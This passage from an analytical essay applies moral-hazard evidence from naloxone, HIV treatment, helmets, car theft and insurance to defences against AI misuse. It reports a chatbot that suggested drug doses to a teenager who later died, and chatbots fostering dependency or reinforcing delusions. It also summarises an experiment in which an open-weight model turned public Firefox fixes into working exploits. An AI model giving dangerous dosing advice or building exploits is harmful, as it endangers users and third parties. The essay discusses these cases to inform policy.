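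Addiction matters for moral hazard in a second way, which partly offsets the first. The more addiction drives a person's drug use, the weaker their consent, but also the less likely they are to use more just because naloxone is available. Newcomers and occasional users have more control, so they are the most able to change their use in response to naloxone. If they are adults who know what they are taking, their consent is also the strongest. The extra drug use that moral hazard produces would therefore tend to be more voluntary than drug use in general.

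Even then, few people on either side of the drug debate accept the third step, that extra risk-taking is the user's own affair. Kleinig rejects what he calls the Victorian idea that people must live with the consequences of their own choices, because nobody is ever as independent as that idea supposes. He also reports that defenders of harm reduction generally concede that causing a significant increase in the activity would count against a programme even if total harm fell. An advocate of adaptation who relies on the case for drug harm reduction therefore cannot dismiss a rise in risky behaviour as harmless.

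Third-party harm also affects what a government may require. Kleinig notes that people are usually reluctant to force safety measures on adults for their own good, but that duties to bystanders can justify compulsion. New York restaurants first asked customers not to smoke, then had to provide separate areas, and finally had to ban smoking. The ban succeeded once the argument moved from the comfort of other diners to their health and that of the staff, who had less choice about being there. By the same reasoning, a government has a stronger case for requiring safeguards on an AI model that could help someone attack a hospital than on one that gives its own users bad advice.

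Drug use harms people who never agreed to it, and many users agree to the risk only in a weak sense. But when naloxone prevents an overdose death, it saves the person who took the drug. A phisher who takes more risks endangers other people's savings, not their own. The difference is one of degree, but it is large for most deliberate misuse of AI.

### HIV treatment and other people's risk

HIV is the best place to look for evidence on whether harm reduction can lead people to endanger others. From 1996, new drug combinations greatly reduced deaths among Americans with the virus, and new infections rose in the same period. Lakdawalla, Sood and Goldman (2006), in *HIV Breakthroughs and Risky Sexual Behavior*, argued that the treatments caused the rise.

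To test whether HIV treatment leads people to have more sexual partners, Lakdawalla and colleagues used differences between states in who qualified for Medicaid, the public insurance programme for people on low incomes. Simply comparing treated and untreated people would not have shown this, because the two groups may differ in health, income or caution. Looser Medicaid rules let more people with HIV get treatment, for reasons that should have little to do with their sex lives. If people with HIV also have more partners in states with looser rules, treatment is a likely cause. The researchers estimated that treatment more than doubled a person's number of sexual partners. They calculated that a change of that size would raise the infection risk of people without HIV by at least 44 percent, and probably leave them worse off overall.

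The method works only if Medicaid rules affect sexual behaviour solely through HIV treatment. States with generous rules may differ in other ways, and Medicaid pays for much else. But other evidence supports the same conclusion. In *Risky Sexual Behavior, Testing and New HIV Treatments*, Mechoulan used data on a high-risk population in San Francisco from 1994 to 2002 and found a sharp increase in risky sex after the drugs arrived, which he attributes at least partly to them. The increase came from people who had HIV tests, while those who did not get tested took fewer risks than before.

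Much of what Lakdawalla and colleagues found is not risk compensation in the strict sense. The people in treatment already had HIV, so sex had not become safer for them in that respect, but they were alive and well enough to have more of it. This is the survival effect again, except that a person saved by HIV treatment could infect others, while an overdose reversed by naloxone is not contagious. The partners took part in the sex, but those who did not know about the infection had not agreed to its risk.

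A protection can still be safe for others despite such a response if it reduces the risk to them enough to outweigh the change in behavior. If treated people double their number of partners, the chance of infecting each one has to fall by more than half before people without HIV are better off. Modern treatment easily meets that condition, because people whose treatment keeps the virus at undetectable levels do not transmit it through sex. A treatment that kept patients healthy without making them less infectious could have been bad for everyone else.

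Even if the 44 percent figure were exactly right, it would not have been a reason to withhold treatment. The patients gained years of life, and most people would weigh that heavily against an added risk to others that condoms and honesty could reduce. A fraudster who gains from society's better defences has no comparable claim. The HIV case is therefore a warning about how far a behavioural response can reach, but the benefits of treatment were much greater than any that AI misuse offers.

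### People who use AI at their own risk

In some uses of AI, as in drug use, the user is the person most likely to get hurt. In a 2026 Kaiser Family Foundation poll, about a third of US adults said they had used a chatbot in the past year for information about their physical health. Some ask about illegal drugs, or about mixing legal ones.

Filter's *Harm Reduction Without Humans* describes how Sam Nelson, a California teenager, asked ChatGPT in November 2023 how much kratom, a plant-based drug, would give him a strong high without an overdose. The chatbot refused and suggested a health professional. He kept asking over the next 18 months, and ChatGPT began to advise him on doses and then to encourage him, at one point suggesting that he double his dose of cough syrup to hallucinate more vividly. In May 2025 he asked about taking the sedative Xanax on top of kratom. ChatGPT told him that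 the combination was dangerous but suggested a dose anyway. He died hours later with both drugs and alcohol in his body. His parents sued OpenAI a year later.

Nelson chose to take the drugs and was trying to be careful, but his consent was poorly informed because the information he relied on was wrong. Unlike a clean needle, a warning followed by a dose suggests that someone has assessed the danger and found a safe way around it, and in this case there was no safe way.

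One proposal in American law would hold chatbots to the duties that courts already impose on pharmacists, whose customers include people who will take a drug whatever anyone tells them. In *Happel v. Wal-Mart* (2002), a pharmacist overrode a computer alert about a customer's allergy without telling her or her doctor. The Illinois Supreme Court held that a pharmacy has a duty to warn when it already has the relevant information. In *Hooks SuperX v. McLaughlin* (1994), Indiana's highest court required pharmacists to stop refilling a prescription for a dangerous drug when the customer was using it unreasonably fast. In *Cottam v. CVS* (2002), a pharmacy gave out a short leaflet that omitted a serious side effect, and the Massachusetts court held that a pharmacy that chooses to give such information must give it completely.

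Nelson's conversations raise all three issues. He had told the chatbot what he had taken, he had been asking about drugs for a year and a half, and he got only a partial warning. Under the proposal, a chatbot would refuse to suggest a dose for a combination known to be dangerous, but would explain why the drugs are dangerous together, describe the signs of an overdose and direct the user to a poison helpline. It would still discuss drugs, because people would otherwise ask friends or internet forums. That claim is plausible, but no published study has measured where people go when a chatbot refuses to answer, or whether they come to more harm there.

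Drugbot, a British chatbot made by the charity Cranstoun and the company Substancy, answers questions about drug safety but not about buying or making drugs. It directs people to human services when it detects signs of overdose risk or first-time injection. General-purpose chatbots are less predictable. Brenda Curtis of the US National Institutes of Health told Filter about a 2024 study in which clinicians assessed AI answers to real questions from online recovery forums. The clinicians often rated the answers warm and of high quality, but some answers were dangerous, including advice to detox at home when medical supervision was needed.

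The evidence on needle exchange and naloxone gives some reassurance that better drug advice from chatbots would not encourage drug use. It applies almost directly, because the drugs and the people are the same. But it doesn't cover a product that adapts to each user over many months and may come to encourage their drug use. If that encouragement increases use, the remedy is to stop it while still giving accurate warnings.

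AI companions, chatbots that play the part of a friend or partner, raise similar questions, but consent is more doubtful. Sewell Setzer III was 14 when he died by suicide in February 2024, after becoming emotionally dependent on a Character.AI chatbot. A federal judge let his family's product liability claims go ahead in May 2025. Few people would say that a 14-year-old had accepted the risk in a way that excuses the company. The effects can also reach people other than the user. In a later lawsuit against OpenAI, the plaintiffs allege that ChatGPT reinforced a user's paranoid delusions before a murder-suicide. If they are right, the murder victim was a third party harmed by someone else's conversations.

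Counts of recorded incidents are a poor guide to how the harm from AI divides between users and third parties. By December 2025, 42 state attorneys general had written to 13 AI companies demanding safety reforms and citing at least six deaths. Figures like this could give the impression that AI mainly harms the people who use it. Deaths linked to chatbots leave a record, such as the 40 hours of chat logs that Nelson's mother went through. But a fraud victim usually cannot find out whether a model wrote the message that deceived them, and a hospital cannot read the prompts of whoever broke into its network. Lists of recorded incidents will therefore tend to miss third parties. They also count events without weighing them, and because they cover only the past, they are little help in judging the risk of rare disasters such as an engineered pandemic, in which nearly all the victims would be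 third parties.

### Do people take less care around those who look protected?

Drug harm reduction mostly protects the person taking the risk, while adaptation to AI mostly protects potential victims, for instance by making a hospital's records harder to steal or a fraudulent message easier to spot. Evidence about whether drug users change their behavior when they are safer is therefore less relevant than evidence about whether people who endanger others take less care when those others look safer. Little evidence of the second kind exists, and the best-known study is about cyclists.

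For *Drivers overtaking bicyclists*, Walker (2007) fitted a bicycle with a hidden distance sensor and rode 320 kilometres around Salisbury and Bristol, sometimes with a helmet and sometimes without, at set distances from the edge of the road. The sensor recorded 2,355 overtaking vehicles, which passed about 8.5 centimetres closer on average when he wore the helmet. A lorry and a bus also hit him, both while he was wearing the helmet, but he left the collisions out of the analysis.

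Walker offered two explanations. Drivers may have thought a collision would do less damage to a rider with a helmet, which would be risk compensation in which someone else bears the added risk. Or they may have taken the helmet as a sign of an experienced rider who was unlikely to swerve, and so responded to the chance of a collision rather than to the helmet's protection. He had no data to decide between them, but doubted that most motorists would regard any collision with a cyclist as acceptable. On separate rides, drivers left about 14 centimetres more room when he wore a long wig and looked like a woman from behind, which also has more than one possible explanation.

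Olivier and Walter (2013), in *Bicycle Helmet Wearing Is Not Associated with Close Motor Vehicle Passing*, reanalysed the same data. After they adjusted for vehicle size, city and the rider's distance from the kerb, the helmet effect shrank to 5.8 centimetres. They then tested whether a helmet made dangerously close passes more likely, using a limit of one metre because many road authorities recommend it. With the helmet, 5.2 percent of passes were closer than a metre, compared with 4.1 percent without, a difference that was not statistically significant. Their own check shows that this result depended on the distance they chose as the limit. An odds ratio above 1 means that passes inside the given distance were more likely with the helmet.

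| Pass counts as close if under | Odds ratio, helmet against no helmet | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| 0.75 m | 1.01 | 0.33 to 3.11 |
| 1 m | 1.13 | 0.76 to 1.68 |
| 1.5 m | 1.21 | 1.02 to 1.44 |
| 2 m | 1.46 | 1.13 to 1.89 |

Olivier and Walter concluded that drivers gave an unhelmeted rider extra room only when they were already leaving plenty. The table supports a weaker conclusion, because only 109 of the 2,355 passes were closer than a metre. The interval for those passes is wide enough to include anything from a modest benefit of wearing a helmet to a two-thirds increase in the odds of a close pass. Olivier and Walter also objected that the sample was so large that a trivial difference became statistically significant. But a large sample only makes small, real differences easier to detect, and whether 6 centimetres matters to a cyclist is a separate question.

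Robinson and Walker (2019) replied in *Bicycle helmet wearing is associated with closer overtaking by drivers* that sorting passes into close and not close throws away most of the information, that the one-metre test had too little statistical power, and that a slightly different definition of "close" would reverse its result. Across all passes, drivers had moved closer by just over a fifth of a standard deviation. Robinson and Walker think this could matter if near misses and collisions lie on a continuum, because a small shift in ordinary passes would then mean a few more crashes. This is possible, but the data don't show it.

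The reply is more convincing on the statistics. Drivers did pass closer on average when the rider wore a helmet. The larger weakness is in the original design, because one man did all the riding, knew what he expected to find, and could have ridden slightly differently with a helmet on without realising it.

A later experiment gives reason for more doubt. In *The influence of a bicycle commuter's appearance on drivers' overtaking proximities*, Walker, Garrard and Jowitt recorded 5,690 passes while Garrard commuted to the edge of London in one of seven outfits, chosen each day by drawing a card. The outfits included a racing kit and a vest reading "Novice Cyclist". Survey respondents rated the racer far more experienced than the novice, yet drivers left both the same room, which counts against the idea that drivers pass closer to riders who look experienced. But the only outfit without a helmet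 got no more room on average than the others, so the experiment shows no clear helmet effect for that idea to explain. It also isn't a clean test of helmets, because the clothes changed along with the headgear.

Drivers left significantly more space for only one outfit, a vest that mentioned the police and warned that the rider was filming. A similar vest reading "POLITE" instead of "POLICE" had no such benefit. With that vest, 43.1 percent of drivers passed within a metre of the rider, compared with 24.5 percent for the police vest. Walker and colleagues could not tell whether the mention of the police or the camera made the difference. Either way, drivers seem to have cared more about possible consequences for themselves than about how well protected or skilled the cyclist looked.

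If the 2007 result is real, it suggests that people can become slightly less careful around others who look protected. Drivers in that study left cyclists 1.33 metres on average, so the adjusted difference is about 4 percent of the usual gap. The closest parallel in AI to a driver passing a helmeted cyclist is someone who endangers others through carelessness, such as a programmer who lets an AI agent work unsupervised on customers' records because the company keeps good backups. The cyclist evidence suggests that such carelessness is worth watching for, and that making the programmer answerable for lost records may do more to prevent it than going without backups. It is much weaker evidence about fraudsters and hackers, who intend to cause harm, while drivers are trying to avoid it.

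## How attackers respond to better defences

Protection affects fraudsters and hackers differently from drug users. Naloxone makes drug use less dangerous for the user, whereas a stricter login system at a hospital makes a break-in less likely to succeed, which lowers the criminal's expected reward. Lower rewards should lead to fewer attacks, so the drug analogy is too pessimistic about adaptation in this respect.

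Most defences don't encourage attackers, but some do, and a simple model of the attacker's decision helps to find the exceptions.

### The attacker's decision rule

An attack is worth making if

pG − c − F > 0

where p is the chance of success, G is what the attacker gains from success, c is the cost of the attempt, and F is the expected punishment, meaning the chance of arrest multiplied by the cost of the penalty.

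Suppose a criminal has a 20 percent chance of extracting $500,000 from a company. The attempt costs $30,000 and the expected punishment is equivalent to losing another $20,000. The attack is then worth 0.20 × $500,000 − $30,000 − $20,000 = $50,000, so the criminal goes ahead. If the company trains its staff and limits who can open sensitive files, the chance of success might fall to 8 percent. The same attack is now worth 0.08 × $500,000 − $30,000 − $20,000 = −$10,000, so the criminal has no reason to try. An imperfect defence is enough to deter this attack if it pushes the chance of success below 10 percent, because the expected prize is then less than the criminal's total costs of $50,000.

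Strategists use the term deterrence by denial for discouraging an attack by making it less likely to succeed. Deterrence by punishment instead raises F, the expected punishment. If the chance of success had stayed at 20 percent, F would have had to rise from 20 to more than 70 to deter the criminal, which would be hard for police to achieve when the criminal lives abroad.

Bernardi and colleagues class both kinds of deterrence as avoidance and staff training as defence. But a criminal who expects the training to work may never send a phishing message, so a good defence can also prevent misuse, as avoidance does.

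*Deterrence and Displacement in Auto Theft* (Gonzalez-Navarro, 2008) uses nearly the same rule for car thieves, except that thieves go to jail only when a theft fails. A defence then both lowers the expected prize and raises the expected punishment. If the criminal in the example faces an average punishment of 25 for each failure, cutting the chance of success from 20 percent to 8 percent raises the expected punishment from 20 to 23. The attack is then worth −13, instead of the −10 it would be worth if the expected punishment stayed at 20.

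The rule also shows why a rise in *attempted* attacks is poor evidence that a defence has encouraged anyone. A criminal determined to succeed once needs five attempts on average if each has a 20 percent chance of success, and twelve or thirteen if a better defence cuts that chance to 8 percent. The company would record more attempts but no more break-ins.

### Attacks that move elsewhere

A criminal who gives up on one target may turn to another. In 1973 American airports installed metal detectors, and far fewer people hijacked planes over the next three years. Enders and Sandler (1993), in *The Effectiveness of Antiterrorism Policies*, studied what terrorists did instead, using quarterly counts of different kinds of international attack from 1968 to 1988. In their statistical model, the number of attacks of each kind depends on recent numbers of every kind, and an extra term switches on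 when a new policy begins. They could therefore see whether a policy against one kind of attack changed the others. The detectors reduced hijackings and incidents involving diplomats, but kidnappings, hostage sieges and assassinations increased. Fortifying embassies led to fewer sieges and, in the long run, more assassinations.

According to University of Alabama's *Researchers Use Economic Tools in Analyzing Terrorism*, other complex attacks such as kidnappings replaced hijackings roughly one for one. If that is right, metal detectors changed what terrorists did more than how often they did it. That could still be worthwhile, because a hijacking endangers a whole planeload of people, but the benefit is much smaller than the fall in hijackings suggests. The evidence is not strong. Public Safety Canada's summary of a systematic review reports that metal detectors reduce hijackings and may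 displace terrorists to other methods, but that there is hardly any high-quality research on counter-terrorism measures of any kind.

Better evidence comes from car theft. Lojack is a radio transmitter hidden inside a car. If someone steals the car, the company switches the transmitter on and the police follow the signal. Thieves can't tell from the outside which cars have one, so they can't avoid the protected cars, and any fall in thefts benefits all owners. Ayres and Levitt (1997), in *Measuring Positive Externalities from Unobservable Victim Precaution*, found that car theft fell sharply in American city centres where Lojack was available, and more modestly in the rest of the state. NBER's *Lojack Benefits All Car Owners in its Area* gives falls of 50 percent in Boston, 35 percent in Newark and almost 20 percent in Los Angeles and Long Beach. These are total declines since Lojack arrived,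 and other causes may have contributed to them. But the effect seems to have been large for a device that only about 2 percent of cars carried.

In Mexico, thieves could tell which cars had Lojack, because Ford fitted it to every new car of certain models in certain states and its dealers advertised which ones. Gonzalez-Navarro found that thefts of those models in those states fell by about 55 percent. But most of the prevented thefts were replaced by thefts of unprotected cars in neighbouring states, especially cars of the same models. Thefts of other cars in the states with Lojack did not change significantly.

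A defence can displace attacks onto people who have no protection, which reduces its overall benefit. This differs from moral hazard because nobody takes more risk as a result of being protected. If a large bank installs conspicuous checks against AI-generated voices, fraudsters may ring a smaller bank's customers instead. Counting only the large bank's losses would then exaggerate the benefit to society.

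The comparison between the two countries suggests two ways to limit displacement. One is to hide the defence. Bernardi and colleagues' idea of planting false documents among real ones works much like Lojack, since a thief who cannot tell which companies do it has to doubt every stolen file. The other is to protect everybody, for instance with scam warnings turned on by default on every phone, which leaves attackers fewer easy targets to move to.

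### Measures that pay the attacker

Ransomware is malicious software that locks an organisation's files until the organisation pays the criminals who installed it. Suppose the company in the example buys insurance that covers ransoms, and so would pay 800 instead of 500. The attack with an 8 percent chance of success, which was worth −10 to the criminal, is now worth 0.08 × 800 − 30 − 20 = 14. The criminal therefore attacks, even though the company's defences are as good as before.

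In this case, insurance is meant to help victims but encourages attackers by increasing what they can gain. It would do so even if it never made a company careless about security.

The effect of insurance on attackers depends on who receives the money. Insurance that covers a hospital's lost income and rebuilding costs does not enrich the criminal. It may reduce the prize, since a hospital that can afford to rebuild has less reason to pay the ransom. Insurance that reimburses ransoms is more dangerous, but an insurer can partly offset this by refusing to cover organisations that lack good backups and access controls. With a prize of 800, the attack stops being worthwhile once the chance of success falls below 6.25 percent.

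Cyber insurance could therefore lead to more ransomware or less, and the data needed to find out are poor. Companies that buy insurance differ in size and wealth from those that do not, so simply comparing the ransoms they pay would be misleading, and many victims keep quiet about paying. Dan Jarvis, the British security minister, told Parliament in December 2026 that the government still lacked a comprehensive picture of ransomware incidents in the country (Martin, 2026, *UK moves forward on ransomware ban, waters down reporting requirements*). It is plausible that insurance has increased ransomware, but establishing this would take much better records of payments.

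A government can also directly reduce attackers' rewards by banning ransom payments. On 3 December 2026 the British government announced that it would forbid schools, councils and hospitals to pay ransoms (Cabinet Office, *Government to make UK hardest place in the world to conduct ransomware*, 2026). The ban will also cover operators of critical infrastructure (Zorz, *UK to ban ransomware payments for public sector, critical infrastructure orgs*, 2026). Martin adds that medium and large organisations will have to report attacks within 72 hours and again after 28 days. Officials had originally wanted all victims to report attacks and to obtain a licence before paying. Under the new plan, victims outside the ban may pay first and tell the government afterwards.

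Under the decision rule, a ban on ransom payments can be very effective. Suppose the original prize of 500 consists of a 400 ransom and 100 from selling stolen data. Without the ransom, even an attack with a 20 percent chance of success is worth 0.20 × 100 − 30 − 20 = −30. A ban could therefore protect a school that has weak defences and no money to improve them.

But a ban deters criminals only if they believe the victim will refuse to pay. A hospital that cannot treat its patients has a strong reason to look for a way round the law, and some gangs will probably test whether it does. The ban may also shift attacks to private companies it doesn't cover, because criminals will know which organisations are banned from paying, just as Mexican thieves knew which Fords to avoid. The British plan still has to pass into law, so there are no results yet.

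### When AI makes attacks cheaper

AI can also bring attackers back when nothing about the victim has changed. If a model does work that a criminal used to pay skilled people for, the cost of an attempt might fall from 30 to 1. The attack with an 8 percent chance of success would then be worth 0.08 × 500 − 1 − 20 = 19. The attacker is responding to the lower cost, not to anyone's protection, so deterrence has lapsed without moral hazard.

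The table gives the value of an attack, in thousands of dollars, under the different assumptions. The last column shows how low the chance of success must be to deter the criminal.

| | Without the defence (p = 0.20) | With the defence (p = 0.08) | Attack stops paying below |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original figures | +50 | −10 | 10% |
| Prize rises to 800 | +110 | +14 | 6.25% |
| Cost falls to 1 | +79 | +19 | 4.2% |
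| Both changes | +139 | +43 | 2.6% |

The defence makes the attack less attractive in every row, although it deters the criminal only in the first. A later rise in attacks therefore doesn't by itself show that the defence failed or provoked the attackers. Suppose a company improves its security, has a quiet year, and then suffers a wave of attacks when AI tools become cheap. The fair comparison is with a company that faced the same cheap tools without the defence, where each attack would have been worth 79 to the criminal instead of 19.

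Cheaper attacks also expose more targets. With the original costs and a 20 percent chance of success, a target is worth attacking only if the prize is above 250. When the attempt costs 1, that threshold falls to 105. Small firms and clinics that were safe because they had too little to steal will need defences too.

The value of c will probably keep falling. Chan's *AI risks from non-state actors* describes how hundreds or thousands of AI agents could search for security holes in parallel, and how AI can write large numbers of phishing messages, each tailored to its recipient. A company that runs a model on its own servers can make an attack harder by refusing a criminal's requests or closing the account. It loses that control if the model has open weights, meaning that anyone can download and run it. The UK AI Security Institute's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models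 on Cyber?* found that recent open models matched the hacking abilities of closed models released 4 to 7 months earlier, down from a gap of 6 to 10 months through most of 2025. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* reached a similar figure with a different index. Defenders thus have roughly half a year after a new hacking ability first appears before it reaches open models and nobody can withdraw it from criminals, so a defence that only just deters attackers now is unlikely to deter them for long.

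### Attackers who accept failure or want mass harm

Some attackers are very hard to deter. A terrorist who is ready to die cares little about prison, and one who wants publicity may gain something even from a failed attack. Threats of punishment have worked poorly against such people. Enders and Sandler found that the Reagan administration's "get tough" policy, which included two new laws in 1984 and a raid on Libya in 1986, had no noticeable long-term effect on terrorism against American interests.

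Denial still helps when deterrence fails, because it stops some of the attacks that people still attempt. If better defences cut each attempt's chance of success from 20 percent to 8 percent, ten attempts produce an average of 0.8 successes instead of two. Failed attempts also use up attackers' money and people and give the police more chances to find the attackers. This is less comforting when a single success would be a catastrophe. If the ten attempts are independent, the chance that at least one succeeds falls from 89 percent to 57 percent, which is still far from safe.

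Chan is particularly concerned about biological weapons because AI may help people without expertise obtain materials and make a pathogen. It might also help them disperse the pathogen, which would otherwise be a major obstacle. In a reply to Chan in the same collection, Michael O'Hanlon suggests screening people who seek access to advanced tools for synthesising genetic material. Such screening could stop an attacker whom no penalty would deter.

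Measures that limit the damage from an attack, such as vaccines and rapid treatment, also lower the gain, G, for an attacker who wants mass harm. A thief gains the victim's money and nothing from the victim's distress, but for someone who wants to kill as many people as possible, the deaths are the gain. In the earlier model, where an actor chooses activity r = 10 − λh, such a person has in effect a negative λ, because they count harm to others as a benefit. With λ = −0.1, halving the harm per unit of activity, h, from 20 to 10 cuts total harm from 240 to 110. It also reduces activity slightly, from 12 to 11, which is the opposite of moral hazard.

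An attacker could show true risk compensation in one situation. A group might hold back from releasing a pathogen for fear that it would spread to their own families and supporters, and a vaccine would reduce that fear. However, a vaccine available to everyone would also protect the intended victims, so the attack would achieve much less. The worrying case is a vaccine that only the attackers have, but that would be part of their weapon rather than an adaptation by society.

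### Fixes that equip attackers

A defence can equip attackers with knowledge or tools they lacked, even if it does not encourage them by making an attack more worthwhile, as a bigger ransom would. For example, a security fix changes a program's code, and people who study the change may discover the flaw it was meant to repair. Anyone who has not yet received the fix is then in more danger than before. Security researchers call the time between a fix becoming public and reaching users the patch gap.

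Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026), in *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, tested whether an ordinary criminal could now exploit this gap with AI. Their team at the research group Epoch AI used GLM 5.3, an open-weight model that the Chinese company Z.ai had released in August. They tried to imitate an attacker with little skill or money, and gave the model only information that was public when each browser version came out. The model produced working attacks on all six versions of Firefox released between 17 September and 26 October, for about $1,000 of computing per version. The fastest took 12 hours to produce. Similar attempts on Google's Chrome failed, although the team spent around $100,000 on them. None of the companies they used to run the model blocked the work.

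The $1,000 figure matches the cost of 1 in the worked example, but it leaves out preparation. The Firefox research cost more than $100,000, including trial runs and building a realistic test environment. That is at least $17,000 for each of six versions, so the lower figure applies to a criminal reusing a system that already works. Ament and colleagues warn that a stronger model or better instructions might have succeeded against Chrome. They make no claim about whether open models help attackers more than defenders overall.

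They recommend that developers keep fixes private until release, and release them faster. Firefox and Chrome issue weekly updates, which may be too slow when an attacker needs less than two days.

The October 2026 emergency repair of PHP, a programming language behind about 70 percent of websites, shows what this involves. The PHP Foundation's *Today's PHP Security Release, and How We're Strengthening PHP Security* (2026) recounts that one of the foundation's developers saw the first signs of a serious flaw in 2024. Nobody knew of a practical way to exploit it, every possible fix risked breaking other software, and the security team, which worked by consensus, could not agree on one. The foundation calls the resulting delay "a structural failure". On 11 August 2026 the security firm Calif, which was auditing PHP under an OpenAI programme, reported that an outsider could use the flaw to run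 their own code on a server. OpenAI independently reported the same underlying fault that day.

The maintainers gave the fixes to the largest web hosts first, to protect as many sites as possible before attackers could study the fixes. On 20 October, two days before the planned public release, the official identifiers of two critical flaws began to circulate online, and the project published the fixes the next day. Arghire (2026), in *PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches*, reports that the first attempts to exploit the flaws came on 17 October and that mass activity began soon after the fixes appeared. Mass activity at that point is what one would expect if the fixes had helped attackers, though the publicity must have attracted some of them too.

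Most of this activity seems to have had little effect. SC Media UK's *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive* and Whittaker's *PHP had a rough week for security* (2026) both describe some real attacks but no mass hacking. By December, Irei (2026) was asking in *PHP2Shell postmortem* whether the security industry had overreacted. Whittaker attributes the lack of mass hacking partly to the quiet distribution of fixes and partly to luck, because the flaws were difficult to exploit. It is impossible to tell from the outcome alone how much each contributed.

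Even if fixes can equip attackers, publishing fewer of them is risky, because an unrepaired flaw is safe only while nobody else finds it. Two teams reported the PHP flaw on the same day, and someone was trying to exploit it before the public had any fix to study. Whittaker thinks those early attackers either stole the details or found the flaws themselves.

An invented example shows why the speed of patching matters. Suppose an unrepaired flaw gives attackers a 1 percent chance each week of breaking into a website. Publishing the fix raises this to 10 percent a week until the site installs it, after which the chance falls to zero. If installation takes two weeks, the total risk is about 19 percent, the same as over 21 weeks with the flaw secret and unrepaired. If it takes two days, the risk is about 3 percent, the same as over three weeks. The PHP flaws had existed for more than a decade,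 so even a slow repair was probably better than none, and a fast one was much better. As AI makes it easier to find old flaws without studying a fix, leaving them unrepaired becomes more dangerous.

Speed and secrecy also cause problems. A hurried fix may not work properly: in November PHP repaired seven more critical flaws, including one that an October fix had only partly repaired (Arghire, 2026, *PHP Patches Seven Critical RCE Vulnerabilities*). Serving the biggest hosts first also means that small sites wait longest, and Whittaker expected many servers to stay unpatched for some time. Attackers shut out by the large hosts would naturally target those servers next. Automatic updates would help small sites, and so would more people to write and check fixes. Between July and mid-October PHP's security team published 15 confirmed vulnerabilities while also working through more than 100 reports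 that were invalid, duplicates or impossible to reproduce.

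## Whether potential victims take less care

Protection can also make the people and organisations that attackers target less careful. A company that expects an insurer to cover its losses may neglect its own security, and a pensioner whose phone flags scam calls may stop questioning the calls it lets through. Of the ways adaptation to AI could encourage risk, this is the closest to the insurance problem that gave moral hazard its name.

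As with naloxone, the person who is protected may respond by taking less care. But people who inject drugs create the danger themselves, whereas a pensioner loses money to phone fraud only if a fraudster calls. This limits how much harm she can do by taking less care. Drug use could in principle triple when it becomes safer, but a potential victim can at most give up every precaution. Losses would grow beyond that mainly if attackers noticed their success and tried more often.

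### Self-protection and self-insurance

In 1972 the economists Isaac Ehrlich and Gary Becker distinguished two things people can do about a possible loss besides buying insurance. Self-protection, such as training staff to recognise phishing, lowers the chance of the loss. Self-insurance, such as keeping backups, lowers its size.

Insurance tends to displace self-insurance, meaning measures that make a loss smaller, because both reduce what a company loses in the same event. A company whose insurer will pay to rebuild its files has less use for backups. The effect on self-protection, meaning measures that make a loss less likely, depends on how the insurer sets the premium. Suppose a company has a 20 percent chance each year of a break-in that would cost it £1 million, and training for £60,000 would halve that chance. Without insurance, the training saves an expected £100,000, so the company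 buys it. With full insurance at a fixed premium, the training saves the company nothing. If the premium instead equals the expected loss, training cuts the premium from £200,000 to £100,000, so the company buys the training.

Ehrlich and Becker expected insurance to discourage self-protection when insurers cannot observe it, according to a passage quoted by the blog Healthcare Economist. When insurers can observe self-protection, insurance may even encourage it. A cautious owner of an uninsured company may be put off paying for training, because if a break-in happens anyway, the company is worse off than if it had saved the money. If an insurer lowers the premium in return for the training, the owner gets a certain benefit instead of an uncertain one.

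### When one firm's carelessness exposes another

A company that neglects its security can endanger others, because a criminal who gets into its network may be able to reach its suppliers and customers. *Interdependent Security* (Kunreuther and Heal, 2002) models this kind of problem with airlines. An airline can screen the bags it checks in, but it also loads bags transferred from other airlines. The bomb that destroyed Pan Am flight 103 in 1988 was in a bag that started in Malta, and nobody inspected the bag at Frankfurt or Heathrow.

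The same arithmetic applies to the computer networks of two firms. Each firm can pay 185 for security that rules out a direct break-in. Without it, the firm has a 20 percent chance of a break-in that costs it 1,000. An unprotected firm also has a 10 percent chance of passing an attack on to the other firm, whose security cannot stop it. The table shows what each firm can expect to pay in security costs and losses.

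| | B invests | B does not invest |
|---|---|---|
| A invests | A: 185, B: 185 | A: 285, B: 200 |
| A does not invest | A: 200, B: 285 | A: 280, B: 280 |

In the model, each firm can suffer at most one loss, so if neither invests, each expects to pay 200 + 0.8 × 100 = 280. Investing lowers A's expected cost from 200 to 185 if B also invests, but raises it from 280 to 285 if B does not. So either both firms invest or neither does, and both would prefer the first outcome.

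Now suppose both firms are investing in security, and B buys insurance that refunds 10 percent of any loss at a fixed premium. Going without security now costs B an expected 180 instead of 200, which is less than the 185 that security costs, so B stops investing. A is then better off stopping too, and its expected cost rises from 185 to 280 even though it has no insurance. This result depends on the numbers chosen, and if security cost 150, the same insurance would change nothing. But the example shows how one firm's moral hazard can harm a third party and make that party less careful as well.

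The incentive to invest weakens further in large networks. In Kunreuther and Heal's version for computers, one infected machine can infect all the others. With ten firms and the same probabilities, security is worth 200 to a firm if the other nine have it, but about 77 if none do.

Government protection can make potential victims take less care or more. Kunreuther and Heal cite work on fire departments which found that more public spending on security tends to reduce private spending. In the two-firm example, suppose a public programme lowers the chance of a direct break-in from 20 to 15 percent. Security is then worth less than 185 to each firm, so both drop it, and each expects to pay 235 instead of 185. If the government instead halves the chance that an attack spreads from one firm to the other, security becomes worth at least 190 to each firm whatever the other does, so both invest.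 Adaptation that contains attacks can therefore make potential victims more careful.

### Warning labels and the things they miss

The best evidence on whether protection makes potential victims take less care comes from labels on false or AI-generated content. *The Implied Truth Effect* (Pennycook, Bear and colleagues, 2020) tested whether readers take a missing warning as a sign that a story is true. In the study, 5,271 Americans saw 12 true and 12 false headlines. One group saw no warnings. For the other, six of the false headlines carried a notice that fact-checkers disputed them. The notice lowered the average accuracy rating of a false headline from 0.220 to 0.187, on a scale from 0 to 1. But the average rating rose to 0.229 for false headlines without the notice, and from 0.530 to 0.542 for true ones.

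A second experiment, with 1,568 people, used a more conspicuous warning and asked what they would share on social media. The researchers stamped "FALSE" on three-quarters of the false headlines. Participants who saw the warnings were willing to share 16.1 percent of the stamped headlines and 36.2 percent of the unstamped false ones, compared with 29.8 percent of false headlines in the group without warnings. Averaged over all the false headlines, the warnings still reduced sharing to about 21 percent. The extra willingness to share unstamped headlines cancelled roughly a sixth of the benefit.

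The offset would be larger if fact-checkers caught fewer false headlines. If both effects stayed the same size, warnings would increase the sharing of false headlines if fewer than about a third of those headlines carried one. But readers should infer less from a missing warning when warnings are rare, so the true threshold is probably lower.

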